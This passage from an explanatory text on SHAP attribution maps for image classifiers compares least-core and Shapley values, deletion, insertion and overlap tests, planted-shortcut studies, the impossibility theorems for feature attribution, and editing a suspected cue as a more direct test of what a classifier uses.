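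A further problem is that the least core usually has more than one solution, as *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* shows (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026). This companion paper by the same three researchers gives an example that we can restate with six slices. Four useful slices add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors add 5 each. The score rises by another 60 only when all four useful slices are visible and both distractors are hidden. The intact picture therefore scores 50, and the picture without the distractors scores 100.

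| Rule | Useful slices (6, 8, 12, 14) | Two distractors | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3, 3 | 56 |
| Least core, first solution found | 6, 8, 12, 44 | 5, −25 | 30 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | 17.5 each | −10, −10 | 30 |
| Least core, nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10, −10 | 30 |

The nucleolus minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on. All three least-core rows solve the problem above equally well, but they would produce very different maps. The first gives one distractor a positive value and the other a large negative one, although the two are interchangeable. The second makes all the useful slices equal, although they are not. The nucleolus does best here but takes a lot of computation.

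This example also shows that hiding one region at a time can mislead. Hiding either distractor alone lowers the score from 50 to 45, because the other still blocks the bonus, so each looks helpful. Their harm appears only when both are hidden. If two regions of a photograph might act as the same kind of cue, such as two watermarks, it is worth hiding them together.

The least core also depends heavily on rare coalitions, which a random sample can miss. In games with 10 or 14 players, Kera and colleagues scored how well each rule's ranking picked out the distractors, where 1 is perfect. The version of the least core with the smallest sum of squares scored 1.00 with every coalition available and 0.88 with a tenth of them. The Shapley values fell from 0.79 to 0.55, so the least core kept its lead. In the marker experiment, though, Nagarajan and colleagues had only 6,400 random coalitions of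 64 patches, a tiny fraction of the total. Kera and colleagues describe the least core's practical advantages over Shapley values as "incompletely understood".

Nagarajan and colleagues present the least core as a complement to Shapley values, which seems right because the two rules serve different purposes. A region's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, on average, as the picture appears piece by piece. The least core divides the score so that no group of regions receives a total too far below what the group achieves alone. A reader of the stove map probably wants to know whether the classifier would be more confident without the fire, and neither rule directly shows that.

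Much of the disagreement arises because the marker's effect depends on how much of the picture is visible. Nagarajan and colleagues treated the marker as a single player and showed each of the other patches with the same probability, then changed that probability between measurements. For ResNet-50, with the same pictures and marker, the marker's average effect on the cat logit was 0.46 above its least-core value at a probability of 0.2 and 0.15 below it at 0.8.

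A reader can look at the individual effects before they are averaged, instead of choosing between two single numbers. Nagarajan and colleagues plot one point for each masked copy, with the copy's score without the region on the horizontal axis and the change from adding the region on the vertical axis. For both the fire and the flag, the points start above zero on the left and end below it on the right. If the region is one slice and the explainer reveals slices one at a time in random orders, it has already calculated these differences, so saving them requires no extra runs of the model.

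## Testing whether a map shows what the model uses

Suppose the water on an egret map is red. A reader might take this to mean that the value shown is close to the water's exact Shapley value, that changing the water in this photograph would lower the egret score, or that the classifier has learned to treat water as a sign of an egret. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Repeating the run or raising the budget tests how accurately the SHAP values were estimated. But even an exact value can fail to predict what happens when someone hides that slice, because it averages over many arrangements of the other slices. A correct prediction about one photograph is also little evidence of what the classifier learned from a million others. Most published tests of explanation methods check predictions about hiding parts of individual images, although people often cite them as evidence of what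 the classifier learned.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test, also called *pixel flipping*, hides the slices one after another, starting with the most important, and records the class score after each step. According to *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), a smaller area under the curve of these scores means the explanation better identified the relevant features. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the most important slices first, so a larger area is better.

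In the first egret example, the Shapley values rank the head first, the body second and the water third. The two tests then give these scores:

| Test | Start | After head | After body | After water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.555 |

Both tests would give an average of 0.47 over all six possible orders, so this ranking does better than chance on each. The tests use only the ranking, so a map with values of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29 would get the same two scores, even though its value for the water is badly wrong.

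If both tests use the same replacement, inserting the most important slices first gives the same curve, read backwards, as deleting the least important slices first. Researchers therefore often run deletion in both orders. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) shows that the order can change which explanation method ranks best. The paper compares Integrated Gradients with two other methods that work backwards through the network. When hidden slices were filled from random training photographs, Integrated Gradients ranked first for deleting the most important slices first, and last for deleting the least important first. With fills from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, its two ranks were swapped.

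One problem is that the score falls at different speeds even when slices are deleted in random order. Blücher and colleagues measured the average class probability over the course of such random deletions. The choice of what replaces the deleted slices changed this average the most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of slices, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the slices. If random deletion already brings the score close to its minimum, deleting the most important slices first can do little better, even with an excellent map.

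Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, is the area between the curves for the two directions. For the egret it is 0.555 − 0.37 = 0.185. Pihlgren and Främling's measure of map quality is the same kind of difference. Blücher and colleagues report that the symmetric relevance gain ranked explanation methods consistently across 40 ways of hiding slices, which makes it harder to choose a test that favours one method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that this risk is real, because seemingly innocent changes to a test's settings can greatly alter the results. It recommends ranking methods across many settings.

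### When the test uses the explainer's replacement

SHAP values are averages computed from the model's scores on masked images. A deletion test that fills removed regions the same way uses some of the same scores, so it gives SHAP an advantage over methods that don't use them.

The white egret shows how this test can give a bad map a good score. Suppose the first egret example used a grey replacement. The earlier map, made with white replacements, gives the head and the water 0.44 each and the white body 0. The table lists the deletion averages for both maps, ranking the head above the water where they tie.

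| Map | Order of deletion | Tested with grey | Tested with white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made with grey | Head, body, water | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Made with white | Head, water, body | 0.455 | 0.36 |

Lower scores are better, so each map does best on the test that uses its own replacement. The white map gets the best score in the table even though it misses the body entirely. The symmetric relevance gain does not fix this, since with white replacements it is 0.22 for the white map and zero for the grey one.

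If a deletion test fills the removed regions with the same replacement the explainer used, a good score is evidence that the map's ranking of regions is a good summary of the model's scores on images masked that way. To find out whether the ranking predicts anything more, the tester needs a different replacement.

### Kernel SHAP and the Partition explainer in recent tests

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) introduces WaFR, a method for explaining very large images, and compares it with 12 others that hide parts of a picture. For ordinary photographs, the researchers used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and removed or restored 1% of the pixels at a time. The comparison also included two maps that contain no information about the model, one random and one brightest in the centre.

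| Map | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Bright centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.117 | 0.557 |
| Partition explainer | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.051 | 0.659 |
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.640 |

The Partition explainer did very well, with the lowest deletion score of any method on ResNet-50. Compared with the random map, Kernel SHAP was barely better at deletion on ResNet-50 and worse at deletion on VGG16, but far better at insertion.

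A random map's better deletion score on VGG16 does not show that Kernel SHAP is less informative about the network. The random map presumably removes pixels scattered across the whole picture, which can confuse a network much faster than removing a few solid patches. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested deletion with random noise and found that the unnaturalness of isolated pixels and the information they carry both contribute to the fall in the score. A map can therefore score well on the deletion test because it damages the picture efficiently.

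The insertion results need a similar correction. ImageNet objects are often near the middle of the picture, where the bright-centre map has its highest values. On ResNet-50, Kernel SHAP beat the random map by 0.293 but the bright-centre map by only 0.069, so a comparison with the random map alone would have made Kernel SHAP look much better.

A third measure hides random sets of patches instead of deleting pixels in a long sequence. It uses rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to test whether hiding sets with more credit changes the score more. On ResNet-50, the Partition explainer reached 0.494 and Kernel SHAP 0.397, compared with 0.184 for the bright-centre map and −0.050 for the random one. Both SHAP methods therefore predicted the effects of hiding patches to some extent, but far from perfectly.

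Danese and colleagues ran every method with its official code and reported settings rather than with the same slices and budget, so their comparison is weak evidence about the two SHAP estimators in general. The Partition explainer usually did better on larger images too. In two collections of photographs of industrial products with small defects, 38% and 75% of its positive credit fell in the box around the defect, compared with 12% and 24% for Kernel SHAP. On entire microscope slides, however, Kernel SHAP was slightly better at separating tumour patches from their surroundings.

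Small samples can make such differences meaningless. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu, 2026) tested five explanation methods, none of them SHAP, on a vision transformer that identifies mineral grains from two microscope images, one in plane-polarised and one in cross-polarised light. The test deleted image slices for 30 grains and compared the result with random deletion orders for the same grain.

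On the cross-polarised images, Grad-CAM beat random deletion by an average of 0.048, a sizeable gain relative to the random score of 0.183, but it did worse than random on 10 of the 30 grains. After correction for 41 comparisons, every confidence interval included zero. Wood and colleagues point out that the intervals are too wide to tell whether the methods are better than random. Researchers who test a SHAP map on a few dozen images and report only an average could easily mistake noise for an improvement.

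### Overlap with the labelled object

Another common test compares the map with a hand-drawn outline or box around the object. According to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), the tester typically keeps the areas of the map above a threshold and calculates their intersection over union with the object. This test doesn't mask the image, so it avoids the problems of replacing masked parts.

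Scoring a map by its overlap with the object assumes that the classifier uses the object. Suppose a classifier labels every picture with open water "egret" and ignores birds. A faithful map of an egret photograph would give all the credit to the water and have no overlap with the bird. A map that wrongly coloured the bird red would get a perfect score. The overlap score would therefore favour a map that hides the shortcut a user most needs to know about.

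Rashid and colleagues, who used overlap to evaluate ShapBPT, say that for the comparison to be fair, the object alone should ideally get the same score as the whole picture. A tester can check this by running the model once more on the object alone. In the first egret example, the bird alone scores 0.80 and the full photograph 0.90, so a good map should put most of its credit on the bird. If the bird alone scored 0.10, a low overlap would not be evidence that the map was wrong.

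Danese and colleagues used a better-controlled version of the test. They joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explained the score for each class in turn. The evidence for a class should be mainly in its own quarter, even if the classifier uses the background of that photograph. Kernel SHAP put 85% of its positive credit in the right quarter and the Partition explainer put 75% there, compared with 25% for a random map. These results are decent evidence that SHAP maps depend on the class and can roughly locate the evidence for it. But the test cannot show whether a map divides credit correctly between the bird and the water, because both are in the same quarter.

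### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether a map exposes a shortcut by training a classifier to rely on one and checking whether the map shows it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three cues in training pictures: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. In hand X-rays, for example, a hospital tag appeared on all the pictures of children before puberty.

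They first confirmed that the classifier had learned the cue by adding it to pictures that the classifier did not already assign to the linked class and measuring how often the label switched to that class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if its label switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

The study tested four attribution methods that use gradients inside the network: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It did not test SHAP. When the X-ray contained the tag and the classifier relied on it, the maps highlighted the tag. Their visual similarity to an ideal map, which marked only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

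The maps also highlighted tags that the classifier did not use. In the dog-breed task, the similarity between plain-gradient maps and the ideal map was 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which classifier relied on it.

In theory, SHAP gives a value of zero to a tag that does not affect the score in any masked copy, by the null player axiom. A gradient-based map does not guarantee this for a slice as a whole. Sampling error can still give an unused tag a small value in Kernel SHAP, and missingness bias can do so in either SHAP method, but false alarms of this size would be surprising.

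When nobody suspects a shortcut, the user may only look at pictures without it, and a map cannot colour a tag that is not in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared maps of tag-free X-rays from the normal classifier and the one that relied on the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps differed. But an engineer with just one classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and the differences do not identify the hospital tag as the cause.

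The study also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. For the classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among participants who had both the warning and TCAV, a method that tests for a concept the user names.

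*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a different way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" at detecting it. This doesn't establish whether a person could identify the shortcut from a single map.

The blurred background could be especially hard for SHAP. If the explainer hides slices by blurring them, an already blurred background barely changes, so its slices would be pale even if the classifier relied on them heavily.

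More recent experiments include SHAP, though the researchers knew where the cue was. A SHAP map would have highlighted the red marker that Nagarajan and colleagues planted, but in a misleading colour on the cat pictures.

Danese and colleagues trained small networks to detect a checkerboard square among squares with other patterns, so they knew where the evidence was in each picture. They then checked whether the highest-ranked pixel on each map was inside the checkerboard. For pictures 512 pixels wide and about 175 model runs, it was inside in roughly 23% of pictures with the Partition explainer and 17% with Kernel SHAP, compared with 99.6% with WaFR. For pictures 1,024 pixels wide and about 190 runs, the SHAP rates fell to about 14% and 9%.

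The SHAP values may still be correct despite these misses. With 175 runs, the Partition explainer can split a picture evenly into only 16 blocks, each 128 pixels wide here. A pixel chosen at random from a large, evenly coloured block will usually miss a small checkerboard inside it, even if the block's total is correct.

### Different models with the same values

Models that behave differently can have identical SHAP values, so more runs cannot solve every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a strong result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear. They call a method complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. Their version of linearity requires that, if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's value depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients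 meet both conditions.

A simple example is a model whose only feature is the opacity of a watermark, from 0 for no watermark to 1 for a solid one. The opacity is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the replacement. Efficiency requires the watermark's value to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone makes the watermark slightly fainter.

| Model | Score at opacity 0 | Score at opacity 0.8 | SHAP value | Score at opacity 0.7 |
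|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Model A does not respond to the small change and model B responds strongly, but their SHAP values are equal. The proof shows more generally that one can construct a model with any behaviour near the photograph and any SHAP value by changing how the model behaves further away.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a user who looks at the values and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the score changes near this photograph" and "it does not". Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first-choice hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the alternative is true. Taking the worst case over all the models allowed, the theorem says that

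$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the values can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with different behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, so their SHAP values show how the score responds to a feature. The proof also covers groups of features, so it applies to slices of an image.

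The theorem's comparison to guessing applies to the worst case, so a trained classifier's SHAP map may still be more informative than a coin flip. The theorem also doesn't cover every change to an image. In the watermark example, removing the watermark completely lowers both scores to 0.10, which matches the SHAP value because the value measures the effect of complete removal. With several slices, a slice's SHAP value may not match the effect of removing it. The two egrets and the bill-and-neck pair had identical values, but hiding one slice left the egret score unchanged and reduced the bill-and-neck score to zero.

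Bilodeau and colleagues also trained 10 networks for each dataset, picked 20 examples and tested whether the attributions predicted the effects of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. On tables of data, simpler methods such as gradients and LIME could do better, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

The image result has limited relevance to slice maps because each feature was a single pixel, and the study sampled only 10 pixels per test. Slightly changing one pixel rarely affects an image classifier's output much, but hiding an egret's head often does. The experiment is a good reason not to use a SHAP map to predict the effect of a small retouch, but it doesn't show how well the map predicts the effect of removing a large part of the image.

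### Irrelevant slices with large values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, using a definition of relevance based on formal logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is dropped. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they conclude that Shapley values should not be trusted as explanations if they can misrank features in this way.

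*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) supports the argument with functions small enough to write out as complete truth tables, so both the Shapley values and the relevant features can be calculated exactly. In an invented example with the same structure, a classifier's egret logit depends on two slices, the bill and the reeds.

| Visible slices | neither | bill | reeds | both |
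|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egret logit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Once the bill is visible, the logit is 2 with or without the reeds, so the bill alone guarantees the score of the intact photograph and the reeds are irrelevant. But the bill adds 1 if it is revealed first and subtracts 1 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0. The reeds add 2 if they are revealed first and nothing if they are revealed second, so their Shapley value is 1. The map would therefore show the reeds in red and leave the bill pale.

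The values in this example were calculated exactly, so sampling error cannot explain them. They are still correct by their own definition, since the reeds do raise the logit when the bill is hidden. It is a mistake to read them as a list of what is sufficient for the intact photograph's score. Whether that makes Shapley values useless depends on how people use them, and many do read maps this way. The objection is therefore stronger against that reading than against the values themselves.

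*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* mentions one proposed repair, which is to combine Shapley values with abductive explanations. A simple way to do this is to change the value function so that v(S) is 1 if the visible slices guarantee the original score and 0 otherwise. The bill's Shapley value is then 1 and the reeds' is 0, as they should be.

The guarantee is hard to establish for a photograph. With 50 slices, checking that one slice fixes the score would mean trying all $2^{49}$ combinations of the others, even with only one replacement for the hidden slices. If the hidden slices could contain anything, a large part of the picture might have to stay visible to guarantee the label. A weaker version would set v(S) to the share of masks that keep the original score while the slices in S stay visible. In the example, this gives the bill 0.5 and the reeds 0, and the explainer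 can estimate it from a sample of masks. But it no longer shows how much the score changes, so it would supplement the ordinary map rather than replace it.

### Editing the suspected cue

The direct way to test whether a classifier uses water to recognise egrets is to change the water in many photographs and see whether the classifier's output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach. They argue that once the user has defined the question precisely, running the model repeatedly can answer it better than complicated attribution methods.

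The experiments on planted shortcuts support them. To establish which classifiers relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues added it to pictures and counted how often the label changed. They then judged the maps against that result. Anyone who can add the tag can run the same test without making a map.

For the egret, a tester could take 200 photographs of birds on dry land that the classifier does not label "egret" and put water around the birds. Suppose 60 of the labels change to "egret". The editing itself might have caused some of these changes, so the tester should also make a second set with sand in the same places, using the same software. If only 6 of those labels change to "egret", the water itself affects this classifier. Removing the water from egret photographs would show how often the classifier depends on it when an egret is present.

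In the rock-image study, Wood and colleagues replaced the whole plane-polarised or cross-polarised image with its average colours for 706 correctly classified grains. Replacing the cross-polarised image lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.419 on average, compared with 0.281 for the plane-polarised one. The cross-polarised image had the larger effect in 20 of the 25 categories, but the plane-polarised image had the larger effect for all three kinds of quartz, although those differences were small and had no confidence intervals. As a rough comparison, this simple edit gave usable information about what the classifier was sensitive to, whereas the deletion test on 30 grains could not distinguish the maps from random orders.

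An edit that replaces an image with its average colours produces an unnatural input, just as hiding a slice does. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) reduces this problem by using computer-generated birds, so that a part can be removed and the classifier's outputs compared. However, its results concern classifiers of artificial birds. For real photographs, the control edit is the best available protection against being misled by unnatural inputs.

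A well-controlled set of such edits gives much better evidence that a classifier has learned to use a cue than a SHAP map does, because SHAP only hides slices of one photograph, often with much of the scene missing.

A map can help people decide what to edit. They won't test a hospital tag they haven't noticed, but a red patch in the corner of an X-ray gives them a good reason to look there. To check a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map for an image that contains the cue and for the class it may favour. To find unsuspected cues, it makes sense to map many photographs, especially ones the classifier gets wrong, and look for red areas that recur outside the object.

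If removing the water from photographs does not change the egret score, the model may still use the water, because a redundant cue, such as reeds beside it, may keep the score up. The tester should then remove both from the same photographs.
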